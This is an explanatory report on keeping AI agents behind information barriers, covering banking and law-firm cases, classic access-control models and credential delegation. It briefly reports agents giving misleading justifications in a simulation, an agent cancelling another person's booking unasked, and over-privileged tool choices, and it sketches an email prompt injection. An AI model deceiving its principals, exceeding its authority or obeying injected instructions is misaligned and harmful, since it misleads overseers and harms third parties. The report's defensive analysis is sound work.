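# Keeping AI Agents from Using Information They Should Not Hold: Access Controls, Information Barriers and Audit Logs

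## What an information barrier is, and what changes when software does the work

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that keeps information held by one part of an organisation from another part. Lawyers also call it an ethical wall, and older texts call it a Chinese wall. Banks, law firms, accountants and online marketplaces need barriers because they deal with people whose interests conflict, and information from one would often help another. In an office, a barrier consists mostly of separate rooms and file servers, lists of who may work on which matter, and staff agreements not to share information across it. Organisations now also give office work to agents, so the barrier has to restrict them too. An agent is software that pursues a task by choosing its own steps, reading data and calling tools, and today it usually runs on a language model.

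The investment bank is the textbook case. One department advises companies on takeovers, so it knows about them well before the public does. Another department trades shares. Bidders usually offer more than the market price, so a trader who knew of a bid in advance could buy the target's shares cheaply from people who did not know. Lawyers call such knowledge material nonpublic information (MNPI), meaning information that is not yet public and would matter to an investor's decision. Trading on it in breach of a duty is insider trading, and securities law requires brokers to guard against it, though they do so unevenly. Staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2012), found a good deal of informal, undocumented contact between groups that held MNPI and groups that sold and traded. At some firms, a senior executive could see one unit's MNPI while running another unit that might profit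 from it. The staff had examined 19 firms, according to the law firm Proskauer.

Law firms and accountants face a different danger, that a new client will want a former client's secrets. The House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998) concerned accountants who had done much of the work a solicitor would normally do in a lawsuit for Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei. About 168 KPMG staff worked for him between 1996 and 1998, and the firm learned what he owned, where he held it, and through which companies. In July 1998 Brunei's investment agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds, which was plainly against the prince's interests. To set up a barrier, KPMG chose staff who declared that they had none of the prince's confidential information, gave them a locked-off room in another building and their own file servers, and deleted the earlier project's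 electronic files. It also promised the court not to use or disclose what it knew.

The Lords stopped the work anyway. One of the judges said the duty "extends well beyond that of refraining from deliberate disclosure" and covers careless leaks too, partly because a client may find it very hard to prove afterwards how the information got out. Lord Millett started from the premise that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". A High Court judge quoted him in a 1999 case about two merging accountancy firms (available on the legal database BAILII) and summarized the test as "will the barriers work?" That judge allowed the merger on condition that three people stayed out of certain colleagues' premises and had no professional contact with them until the related lawsuits ended.

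Some companies compete with their own customers. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) describes the concern that Amazon was using sellers' unpublished data on revenues, shipments and shoppers' visits to adjust its own retail decisions. Amazon offered to stop, and the Commission made Amazon's commitments legally binding in December 2022. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments*, Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, compared the arrangement to a data silo and stressed that it covers algorithmic tools as well as employees.

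### Reading, using and passing on

Restricted information is information that a given person, team or agent may not read, use or pass on for a particular task. A barrier may forbid any one of these acts without forbidding the others. British rules already distinguish passing information on from using it. The UK financial regulator's definition in *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* covers information that must be "withheld from, or not to be used for" clients of another part of the business. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* also has one paragraph on withholding information from a client and another on not using it for that client's benefit.

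WealthBriefing's *The control of access to inside information* describes a criminal case at the bank UBS that shows all three acts in sequence. A compliance officer was on the bank's list of people entitled to see inside information, though she had no business reason to look at it. She read about deals and told an accomplice outside the bank, who then traded. A court convicted her on five counts of insider dealing. The bank had access control, meaning a check that allows or refuses each request to read or change something. The check allowed her requests because she was on the list, and it did not control whom she told or what he bought afterward.

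Amazon has a legitimate reason to read its sellers' data, because a marketplace cannot ship orders or pay sellers without processing it. The commitments therefore restrict how Amazon uses the data. It may use shipment figures to run the warehouse, but not in its own retail business. An access check based only on who opens the file cannot distinguish between these uses. The commitments also cover aggregate figures and data "derived from" sellers' activity, so Amazon cannot avoid them by averaging the numbers first.

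Information can also shape a decision without anyone stating it. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated a company in which a four-person team left it to personal agents to decide who would do which work. Some agents had a private preference to avoid an assignment, and the agent chairing the discussion kept pressing for concrete reasons. Of the 135 agents that pursued such a preference, 107 gave a misleading justification. A filter searching their messages for the true reason would probably have found nothing, even though that reason was driving the negotiation.

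Information can also cross a barrier without anyone writing it down. In the 1999 merger case, a witness for the clients feared that "even an innocent answer, or a silence" could help the other side. If an agent discusses every listed company except one, a trader has good reason to look at that one.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bank's advisory team and trading desk use the same research agent. The advisory team has written a memo about a client's secret plan to take over Company A, whose publicly traded shares the trading desk buys and sells. Whichever team is using the agent is its principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose authority it borrows. A trader then asks the agent for a summary of everything the bank knows about Company A.

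*GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) describes a hypothetical accident almost exactly like this one. A sales trader asks an internal assistant to summarise the bank's activity in a company's stock over the past 30 days. The answer gives the average trading volume, then adds that the company's acquisition by another is due to be signed next Wednesday. A broad question and a badly placed document are enough to cause the leak, without an attacker or any rule-breaking by the trader.

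An agent is built around a language model, which receives text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a conversation does not change them. Everything else the model can use is in its context, the text it receives before producing its next output: its instructions, the trader's question, documents, and the results of earlier steps. Much of the context comes from retrieval, which searches the organisation's documents and adds the matches.

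Tools let the agent act. The model writes a request, for instance to look up a price or send an email, and ordinary software carries it out. The bank can put an enforcement point between the two, a component outside the model that every request must go through and that can refuse it. Many agents also have a stored memory, notes that the software saves at the end of one session and loads into the context of a later one. The agent also holds delegated credentials, digital keys that show other systems whose authority it is using.

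Restricted information can enter or leave at every one of these parts.

| Part | How the deal can get in | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Engineers train the model on deal documents | Answers to any user may reproduce or reflect them |
| Context | An adviser pastes in the memo, or a search result contains it | Every later output in the session may depend on it |
| Retrieval | A search on Company A returns the memo | The search query itself names the deal to an outside search service |
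| Tools | A calendar lookup shows meetings with the bidder | An email, a saved file or a share order carries it away |
| Stored memory | The software saves a note from the advisers' session | The same note loads into a trader's session |
| Delegated credentials | Broad credentials open folders closed to the trader | The agent passes its credentials to a second agent |

The ways information leaves an agent are easier to overlook than the ways it gets in. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The paper identifies four steps that each need separate permission: reading the records, sending them to an outside service for processing, sharing the draft with another agent for review, and delivering the result. If the bank's agent sends the deal memo to an outside service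 to be condensed, it has disclosed the memo before anyone sees the summary.

Restrictions on information can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested agents on invented scenarios involving private facts, such as a therapy appointment or an immigration consultation. When one agent summarises a conversation for the next, the summary can keep the fact but omit the restriction on it. The paper attributes this to the way current models compress dialogue, so it can happen without an attacker. In the bank, "Company A bid likely in March, advisory team only" could reach the second agent as "Company A bid likely in March".

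### How an agent differs from an employee

A banker normally works on one side of the barrier, but a shared agent works on both, often within the same minute, so it is always in the position of the executives who worried the SEC. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers typically train models for one user and one context, and the models do not reliably keep different principals' information apart. The older rules also assume that different people hold different information. Under the FCA rule, a firm with a proper barrier does not count as acting with knowledge that none of the individuals involved had. It is harder to say who "had" the memo when one program has read it for one team and is now advising the other.

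Agents also read far more than people do. An employee with access to too many folders will never open most of them, so a mistake in the permissions can remain harmless for years. A search tool searches all of them for every question. In another of Shen's scenarios, a team member asks for a summary of the interviewers' opinions of a job candidate, and the assistant includes points from a private chat between two colleagues.

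The difference that weakens conventional controls most is probably that an agent chooses its own way to complete a task. *Trilemma* recounts a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's booking through an unsecured interface. The man had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it.

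Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its present task needs, becomes ambiguous here because what the task needs depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of writing the same report. One processes approved records locally, and the other pulls in a larger data set and sends it to an outside service. The second plan may need all of its permissions even though the task does not. They therefore apply the rule when the agent chooses a plan. Among the plans π that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set already granted. If it finds none, it can ask for more authority or offer a more modest result. For the trader's question, a summary from public filings and the desk's own records would meet this condition, but a search of the whole bank would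 not.

Some of the differences help the bank. People cannot forget information on request. To show that its barrier held, KPMG had its solicitors track down the staff who had worked for Prince Jefri. Of these, 146 confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team, and 23 had left the firm and could not be traced. An agent can start each session with an empty context, and the bank can run one copy for the advisers and another for the traders, as Shen recommends for divisions that a barrier already separates. But emptying the context does not delete stored notes, saved files or sent messages, and copying an agent's memory can spread information about the deal if the memory already contains it.

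The bank can also run the same episode twice, which no court could do with KPMG's accountants. It can record everything that entered the agent's context when the trader asked about Company A, then run the agent again with only the deal memo removed. If the advice changes, the memo was influencing it, whatever reasons the agent gave. This test checks for noninterference, the ideal that what one side of a barrier can observe does not depend on the content of the restricted information.

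Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester has to fix the randomness or compare many runs of each version. Live sources change, so the rerun needs the original search results and prices. The vendor may also have replaced the model in the meantime. Shen asks firms to document the exact model version, the data feeds and the version of their own software around the model whenever they rely on a result. He is worried about colleagues feeding an assistant doctored data, but the same records also make the rerun possible.

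### The controls, in the order in which they act on the data

1. Separation in training keeps the deal memo out of the data that shape a shared model's weights, or gives each side of the barrier its own model.
2. Access rules state who may read and write which documents, and the enforcement point checks each request against them.
3. Delegated permissions settle whose authority a request carries. For the trader's question it should be the trader's, and only for as long as the question takes.
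4. Filtered retrieval removes documents and stored notes that the trader may not see before they reach the context.
5. Information-flow control takes over once the agent has read something. It gives data a label, a tag that says who may receive them or how far they can be trusted, carries the label along as the agent processes the data, and blocks outputs to recipients the label forbids. Labels tend to spread until almost everything in a system counts as restricted, which engineers call label creep. The way back is declassification, an authorised decision to remove or relax a label so that the information may go out.
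6. The agent's own restraint is what remains when the memo is already in the context and only an instruction tells the model not to use it.
7. The audit log records who or what accessed which data, when, and under whose authority. By the time anyone reads it, the trader usually has the answer.

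## The formal rules for who may read and write what

Most of the formal rules that an enforcement point can apply date from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when a user was a person at a terminal, and they grew out of military secrecy. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave the first widely used mathematical model of a computer that holds secrets at several classification levels.

### Ranked levels

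Their model has objects, which hold information, and subjects, which are running programs. A file is an object and a text editor is a subject. Each carries a label, and in the simplest version the labels are ranks: unclassified, confidential, secret, top secret. With λ(s) for the label of subject s and λ(o) for the label of object o, Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, states the two rules like this:

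- **No reading up:** s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **No writing down:** s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The ban on writing down is less obvious than the ban on reading up, so Sandhu explains it with an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick uses a text editor that Harry wrote, which secretly copies Tom's file to a place where Harry can read it. Dick has done nothing wrong, and the permissions on Tom's file don't prevent the leak because they don't restrict copies. If Tom and Dick work at the secret level and Harry is unclassified, the ban on writing down stops the leak, because an editor running at secret can write only to files at secret or above, which Harry cannot read.

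The writing rule applies to programs, not to people. An officer with secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because her employer trusts her to keep secrets out of it, but she must first log in at the unclassified level so that her program cannot read secret files. Oddly, the rule also lets an unclassified program overwrite a secret file it cannot read, so some systems let programs write only at their own level.

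A language-model agent should be treated as a program under these rules. Sandhu distrusted programs because someone might have hidden harmful code in them, and an agent can similarly pick up harmful instructions from a document it reads. He also assumed that anything a program has read may end up in anything it writes. This worst-case assumption is reasonable for an agent, because the model computes each output from its whole context.

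Ranked clearances cannot keep client files separate when a bank advises two rival oil companies whose files are equally secret. If both files are marked "secret", anyone cleared for one can read the other, and if one is ranked higher, anyone cleared for that file can read both.

Military systems deal with this by adding categories, such as project names. A label consists of a rank and a set of categories. To read a file, a person needs at least the file's rank and all of its categories. Someone labelled (secret, {Oil A}) cannot read a file labelled (secret, {Oil B}), and vice versa. This keeps the files apart, but somebody has to decide in advance which categories each analyst gets.

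### Rules that depend on what someone has already read

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes a rule for financial firms under which the files an analyst may read depend on those he has already read. A new analyst may take on any oil company, but once he has seen its files, he may not see those of any other oil company. In one example, a manager wants User-A to cover for a sick colleague. The manager needs to know whether User-A has already opened the file of a rival to the colleague's client, but a Bell–LaPadula label shows only what User-A may read, not what he has read.

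Brewer and Nash sort information into three layers. The lowest layer consists of objects, each about a single company. All the objects about one company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. For an object oᵣ, they write yᵣ for its dataset and xᵣ for its class. The system also keeps a table N, whose entries all start as false. The entry N(u, r) becomes true once subject u has accessed object oᵣ.

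The read rule then lets subject u access oᵣ if and only if, for every object o_c with N(u, c) true,

x_c ≠ xᵣ or y_c = yᵣ.

A subject may read an object only if everything the subject has already read comes from either a different class or the same company. A subject who has read nothing may read anything, but no subject can read data from more than one company in a class.

In their example, a firm holds files on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. The two oil companies form one class and the bank is alone in another. Suppose the firm enforces only the read rule for now.

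| Step | What happens | Read so far by that user | Does the read rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User-A opens Oil Company-A | Nothing | Yes, a first choice is free |
| 2 | User-A opens Bank-A | Oil Company-A | Yes, a different class |
| 3 | User-A tries Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | No, a rival in the same class |
| 4 | User-B opens Oil Company-B | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 | User-A copies an Oil Company-A figure into Bank-A's file | Oil Company-A, Bank-A | The rule does not cover writing |
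| 6 | User-B opens Bank-A | Oil Company-B | Yes, a different class |

After step 6, User-B has information about both oil companies, even though the system checked and correctly allowed every read. Neither user needs to have meant harm. User-A may have thought the figure belonged in a note on the bank's lending.

The write rule blocks step 5. A subject may write to an object o_b only if the read rule permits access to it and the subject has not accessed any object oₐ with

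yₐ ≠ y_b and yₐ ≠ y₀.

Here y₀ is the dataset for sanitised information, which is information disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. User-A has read Oil Company-A's data, which is neither Bank-A's nor sanitised, so User-A may not write to Bank-A's dataset. Brewer and Nash prove that under this rule unsanitised information never leaves its own dataset.

Everyone may read the sanitised dataset, so an analyst can compare one oil company with the rest of its industry. Brewer and Nash assume that the disguise works and don't address the problem of someone guessing the source. That assumption is probably weaker now, because a model trained on the public filings of every oil company is well placed to work out which one a disguised figure describes.

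### The trouble with the write rule

The write rule is much stricter than it looks. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that anyone who has read two companies' data can no longer write anything. Someone who has read only one company's data can write only to that company's files, and so cannot post even to a public notice board. This means nobody who has seen the raw data can write the sanitised version, so the firm needs an authorised exception (declassification) to produce it.

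*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxed the write rule and let the conflicts change over time instead. In the example, User-A could write to Bank-A's file, but from then on the file would be off limits to anyone who had read Oil Company-B's data.

Sandhu's solution was to distinguish a person from the programs she runs. Jane, a consultant, may work for both a bank and an oil company, but in separate sessions. Each session has a fixed label, and its programs can read and write only that client's files, though they can also read public material. Jane's own label records everything she has ever read. It can rise but never fall, which engineers call a high-water mark.

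For two classes, banks and oil companies, Sandhu would write Jane's label as a pair. Her label starts as [⊥, ⊥], where ⊥ means "nothing from this class". It becomes [1, ⊥] after she reads about bank 1, and [1, 2] after she reads about oil company 2. If she then asks to read about oil company 1, her label would need two oil companies in the same position. Sandhu assigns all such combinations to a top label that no user may have, so the system denies her request.

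He presented this as a refutation of Brewer and Nash, who had said that Bell–LaPadula could not express their policy. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as Bell–LaPadula. Labels in that model normally stay fixed, but Jane's label rises, and it serves the same purpose as the table N.

An older version of the high-water mark, from a 1969 time-sharing system, raised the labels of files. If someone writing a secret report looked up a word in a shared dictionary, the dictionary became secret too, which is a simple case of label creep. Sandhu avoids this by raising only the reader's label.

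### One shared agent, or one for each side

An agent that starts each session with an empty context and keeps nothing afterwards resembles one of Jane's programs in Sandhu's account. An agent with stored memory resembles Jane herself, because it still has what it read in earlier sessions. *SPA* (2026) describes the FIDES system, in which an agent's context takes the combined label of all the information the agent has seen. This label is a high-water mark for a single context, but a shared agent with memory needs a high-water mark that lasts as long as its memory.

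A law firm with nine clients (three banks, three oil companies and three insurers) might give all its lawyers one shared agent with a permanent memory and enforce the Brewer–Nash rules properly. Once the agent has read the files of one client in each industry, it can never read those of the other six. It becomes useless even sooner, because once it has read a second client's file, the write rule stops it from saving anything to any client's file.

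Adding agents helps. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many subjects as its largest class has companies, which here is three. Three agents could read all nine clients' files between them, but each would have read three clients' data and so could write nothing. The firm needs nine agents for every client to have one that can also write.

An engineer who finds the agent locked out may be tempted to clear its access record, but the record can also be cleared by accident. If the access check identifies an agent by its session number, every new session starts with an empty record, and the read rule then lets the agent open any file it requests. This is safe only if the agent keeps no information from earlier sessions. If the software loads a stored note about Oil Company-A and the agent then opens Oil Company-B's file, the barrier has failed even though every check passed.

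| | Memory survives | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| **Record of past reading survives** | The barrier holds, but the agent cannot work for any rival of its earlier clients | The barrier holds, but the lockout no longer protects anything |
| **Record dropped** | The barrier fails | The barrier holds, provided working files and caches have gone too |

Sandhu says in a footnote that a consultant who has learned about companies elsewhere should start with a label that reflects that knowledge. An agent's starting label should likewise combine the labels of everything the agent loads at startup, including stored notes and saved files.

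Shen advises running a separate copy of the agent for each side. In practice, each copy, or instance, therefore also needs its own state, meaning its own context, stored memory, working files, caches and credentials. Each instance gets a fixed label when it starts and never works for the other side. When the matter closes, the firm can delete the instance and its state without depriving any other client of an agent.

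The model also works for the bank from the previous section, where the conflict is between two jobs rather than two clients. The bank can put the advisers' deal file on Company A and the trading desk's book in Company A's shares into one conflict class. The advisers' instance may open the deal file, the traders' instance may open the book, and neither may open both.

Even with separate agent instances, the system still needs a record of what each person has read. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each pairing of a user and a program as a separate subject, because a user could then read about two rivals by switching programs. An analyst could do the same with two agent windows open. When someone opens an instance, the system therefore has to compare the instance's label with that person's record, then update the record.

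A coordinating agent can also undo the separation. A firm-wide assistant that reads summaries from both sides of a barrier is again a shared agent, however many separate instances work beneath it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a main agent delegate work to a subagent and receive a labelled answer. The main agent can pass the answer on unread, but reading it raises the main agent's own label.

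### Noninterference

Oil Company-A cares little about who opened which file as long as its rival learns nothing. Rules for reading and writing serve that goal, but an access check cannot guarantee it, as the UBS case showed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the same problem with a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one particular server but could then send the key elsewhere.

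In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) precisely defined this goal, called noninterference, to mean that nothing one group of users does may affect what another group can see.

Formally, let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

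out(u, w) = out(u, P_G(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Let G be the bank's advisers and G′ its traders. The rerun in the previous section removed only the deal memo, but this definition requires removing everything the advisers did. Every trader must still see exactly what they saw before, including error messages and refusals. One successful rerun proves little, because the definition covers every possible sequence of commands.

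Because a model's answers vary randomly, the comparison for agents must use probabilities. Each possible answer must be as likely with the advisers' commands as without them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for programs that call language models. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

Enforcing access rules does not by itself guarantee noninterference. Rushby (1992) shows in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that the Bell–LaPadula rules do guarantee it if permissions never change and every program meets three conditions. The program's outputs must depend only on objects it may read, any new values it writes must also depend only on those objects, and it must change only objects it may write to.

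These conditions are easy to break with an agent. Suppose the bank has trained a shared model on its deal documents. The traders' instance never opens the memo on Company A, and the log would show no access, but its answers may still depend on the memo through the model's weights. The access rules don't cover this use of the memo unless the bank also labels the weights and restricts who may use them.

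The mechanisms that enforce the rules can also leak information. Rushby notes that two of the operations Bell and LaPadula proposed for managing permissions allow insecure flows, because their model does not treat the permission tables as objects. The history in the Brewer–Nash table can also leak information when two sides share an agent. If a bank's advisers use a shared agent on the Company A deal, its record then bars it from the trading book in Company A. When a trader next asks about her own position, the agent refuses for the first time. She hasn't read the memo, but she can guess that something is going on at Company A. Giving each side its own instance prevents this, because the advisers' work then can't block the traders' instance.

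Noninterference can also be too strict. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The network side must receive the encrypted message but never the plain text, and strict noninterference would forbid both. He develops a version in which one side may affect the other only through a named intermediary. In a bank, that could be the compliance officer who decides when traders may hear about a deal. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, checks permissions and information flows where an agent calls other software, but does not claim to establish noninterference.

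### The confinement problem

Sometimes the agent, or part of it, belongs to somebody else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives data to another party's program and wants to be sure the program passes it to nobody but the customer. A bank that sends its deal memo to an outside model provider is in this position. Lampson observed that the customer can point to wrong answers as evidence that the service did its job badly, but will usually see no sign of a leak.

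The first leak on Lampson's list is memory. A program that stores data between calls can save a customer's data and pass it to the program's owner when the owner calls it. Lampson concluded that "a confined program must be memoryless" from one call to the next. He also considered forbidding the program to call any other program, which would be enough but is impractical. His workable rule is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. For an agent, this rule covers every search service, tool and second agent it uses. The bank has to trust some parts of the system, including the enforcement point.

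Stored files are the easiest route out to understand, and Lampson thought fairly simple techniques could close it once designers had found all the places where a system stores things. Ordinary business outputs can also carry information. For example, the owner of a service has to see the bill and can infer something about the work from its size. Lampson's third route is the covert channel, which nobody intended for passing information. His example is a program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs can detect.

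Sandhu says the Bell–LaPadula rules do not cover covert channels, because they deal only with objects meant for sharing data. Running separate instances also leaves these channels open if the two sides' agents share hardware or a usage allowance. Lampson proposes letting the customer fix in advance what goes into such a channel, for example by agreeing the price before the work starts. Where that is impractical, he suggests limiting how much information the channel can carry and accepting the remaining leakage.

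## Whose permissions the agent uses: identity, delegation and credentials

Every access rule depends on knowing who is asking. When a trader opens a file herself, the document store checks her rights, but when an agent opens it for her, the store checks the credential the agent presents, which the bank chooses. In the earlier example, the trader asks a shared agent for everything the bank knows about Company A, and the advisers' deal memo is in the same store.

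The simplest arrangement gives the agent a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a person. Because the agent works for both advisers and traders, engineers let the account open both sides' folders. When the trader sends her question, the agent logs in under its own account, which is allowed to open the deal memo. The store never receives the trader's name, so the barrier depends on the language model leaving the memo out of its answer. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes a similar arrangement as typical, with companies configuring an agent with a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool its role might need.

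The agent can instead run with the user's permissions. The trader signs in, and the agent receives a token (a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission) issued in her name. Every search then runs as though she had typed it, so the store blocks the agent from opening the deal memo, just as it would block her. But the agent can also open everything she can, including files unrelated to Company A, and it can send email as her.

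With a task grant, the agent has its own identity. Its token names both the agent and the trader, lists what the task needs (say, Company A's public filings and the desk's book in its shares) and expires after ten minutes. The agent can read only the documents that are in the grant and that the trader may also read. If the bank checked only the grant, the agent could read documents that the trader may not, as it could with a service account, though the grant would list fewer documents.

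| What the agent can open for the trader | Service account | Borrowed rights | Task grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's annual report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading desk's book in Company A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading desk's book in Company B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Salary file left open to all staff by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deal memo on Company A | Yes | No | No |

If an adviser asks the same question, an agent using the service account leaks information the other way by showing him the trading book. Under the other two arrangements, he can get the deal memo but no trading positions.

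### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the service account's weakness its name. A company that rented out computer time let its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, store usage statistics in a system folder. The compiler could write to any file in that folder, which also held the billing records. Customers could choose a file name for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

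The operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler had authority from the company and a file name from the customer, but it could not indicate which of the two it was acting for. Hardy proposed that the customer supply permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write to that file only if the customer could. A token issued in the trader's name limits an agent in much the same way.

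An agent is easier to turn into a confused deputy than a compiler is, because it acts on ordinary sentences, which can come from someone other than the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, an email in the trader's inbox could contain instructions to forward her positions to an outside address. Limiting the agent to the trader's own permissions wouldn't prevent this, because she is allowed to read her positions and send email.

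### Files that staff could always open but never found

An agent that uses the trader's rights also gets every old mistake in her permissions. Suppose she can open 5,000 folders and opens 50 of them in a year. If an adviser saves the deal memo in one of the 5,000 by mistake, she has about a 1 percent chance of opening that folder that year, assuming she picks at random. The agent searches all 5,000, so her first question about Company A is likely to turn up the memo.

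Her permissions have not changed, so an access review that compares this month's rights with last month's would find nothing. The bank has to correct the folder permissions before it connects the agent, or grant the agent access only to specific folders. Filtering the search results, covered in the next section, relies on the same permissions, so any errors in them carry over.

### Answers that several people will read

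Staff also put questions to agents in shared channels, where everyone present sees the reply. Borrowed rights fail there because the agent uses the rights of the person who asked, while the answer goes to the whole channel. The safe rule is that an answer may draw only on what every recipient may read. For recipients 1 to n, that is the intersection of their permissions:

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Suppose the bank holds six documents on Company A: (1) the annual report, (2) an in-house industry study, (3) the desk's trading book, (4) client orders, (5) the deal memo and (6) the deal timetable. An adviser may read 1, 2, 5 and 6, a trader 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a sales assistant only 1 and 4. The trader asks the question.

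| What the agent draws on | Documents | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Union of everyone's permissions (service account) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| The trader's own permissions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| Intersection, with trader and adviser in the channel | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Intersection, with the sales assistant there too | 1 | 1 |

An agent using the service account would show the trader two documents from the advisers' side and the adviser two from the traders' side. Even if it used the trader's rights, it would show the adviser documents 3 and 4.

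Each new member can only shrink the intersection, and in a channel of 200 people the agent may be able to use little beyond public filings. Answering the trader in a private message is usually better than loosening the rule, because she can then have all four of her documents.

People who join a channel later can often read its history, so the bank must either hide the agent's earlier answers from them or first check that they may read the documents behind those answers. The rule also covers anything already in the agent's context, such as a deal memo it opened for an adviser earlier in the thread.

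### Cutting the grant down to the task

Agents often get their permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on an account at another service without learning the account's password. Each OAuth token carries scopes, which are named sets of permitted operations. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a scope that shows only when someone is free, rather than their full calendar. The full calendar could reveal an adviser's meeting with the bidder.

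Somebody has to pick the scopes, and Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, let software do it. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to carry out. A solver then chooses scopes so as to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v,

where x_v is 1 if the solver picks scope v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. The chosen scopes must cover every operation in the plan. If they go beyond what the user has already granted, the software asks her to approve the addition.

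Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately does not always minimize an agent's access. Suppose a task needs two operations, and scope X (5 operations) or scope Z (8 operations) would permit the first, while scope Y (6 operations) or Z would permit the second. Choosing separately gives X and Y, whose sizes add up to 11, while Z alone would permit both operations with a size of 8. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be permitted by more than one scope.

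Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes. Commercial models found the narrowest sufficient set in 70–83% of cases and open-source models in 20–34%. Real products also requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when its advertised functions needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, though the connector was described as read-only. Zhu and colleagues found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

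Their solver and checks added only 1–6% to running time. They did not measure task success, but argue that ordinary tasks don't suffer because the planned operations always fall within the grant. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, depending on how cautious she was. People who see that many prompts may well stop reading them.

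A task sometimes has no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) compared the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their office services. For 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30–33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks, several grants were each sufficient and impossible to trim further, yet they authorised different operations. MiniScope chooses between such grants by counting operations, but the grant with the fewest may not be the least dangerous. A bank would probably prefer a grant with twenty harmless extra operations to one whose only extra operation is reading deal folders.

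Letting the agent make the choice as it works is worse. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, and did so more often after a temporary failure.

### Handing authority on, and taking it back

In MiniScope, the agent never holds the user's real credentials. It gets a session token that works only with MiniScope, which checks each request and adds the real credential before forwarding the request to the service. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the access currently granted but can't steal the credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter version called SUDP, in which the user approves a precise description of one operation and a custodian that holds the credential carries out exactly that operation.

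When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second should receive no more authority than the first. Cryptography can guarantee this. A service issues a token with the signature s₀ = MAC(K, id), where K is a key only the service knows, id identifies the token, and MAC is a function that nobody can run backwards or compute without the key. Any holder can add a restriction c₁ and replace the signature with s₁ = MAC(s₀, c₁). When the token comes back, the service recomputes the chain of signatures from K and enforces every restriction in it. The next holder has s₁ but not s₀, so it can add a restriction c₂ but can't remove c₁.

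Suppose the trader's agent may read Company A's filings and the trading book until 10:30. It asks a second agent to summarize the filings and adds two restrictions to the token, "filings only" and "until 10:10". The second agent can't open the trading book, even if the filings contain instructions to do so. However, the chain of restrictions doesn't show that the original grant was right. In some systems, a language model chooses that grant by comparing the wording of the task with that of the scopes. The chain also doesn't stop the first agent from pasting the trading book into its message to the second.

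Taking authority back during a task is harder. If compliance withdraws the trader's access to the book at 10:05, a store that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will accept a one-hour token issued at 10:00 for another 55 minutes, and a ten-minute token issued at the same time for another five. The store can prevent this by checking with the issuer on every request, but this adds some delay.

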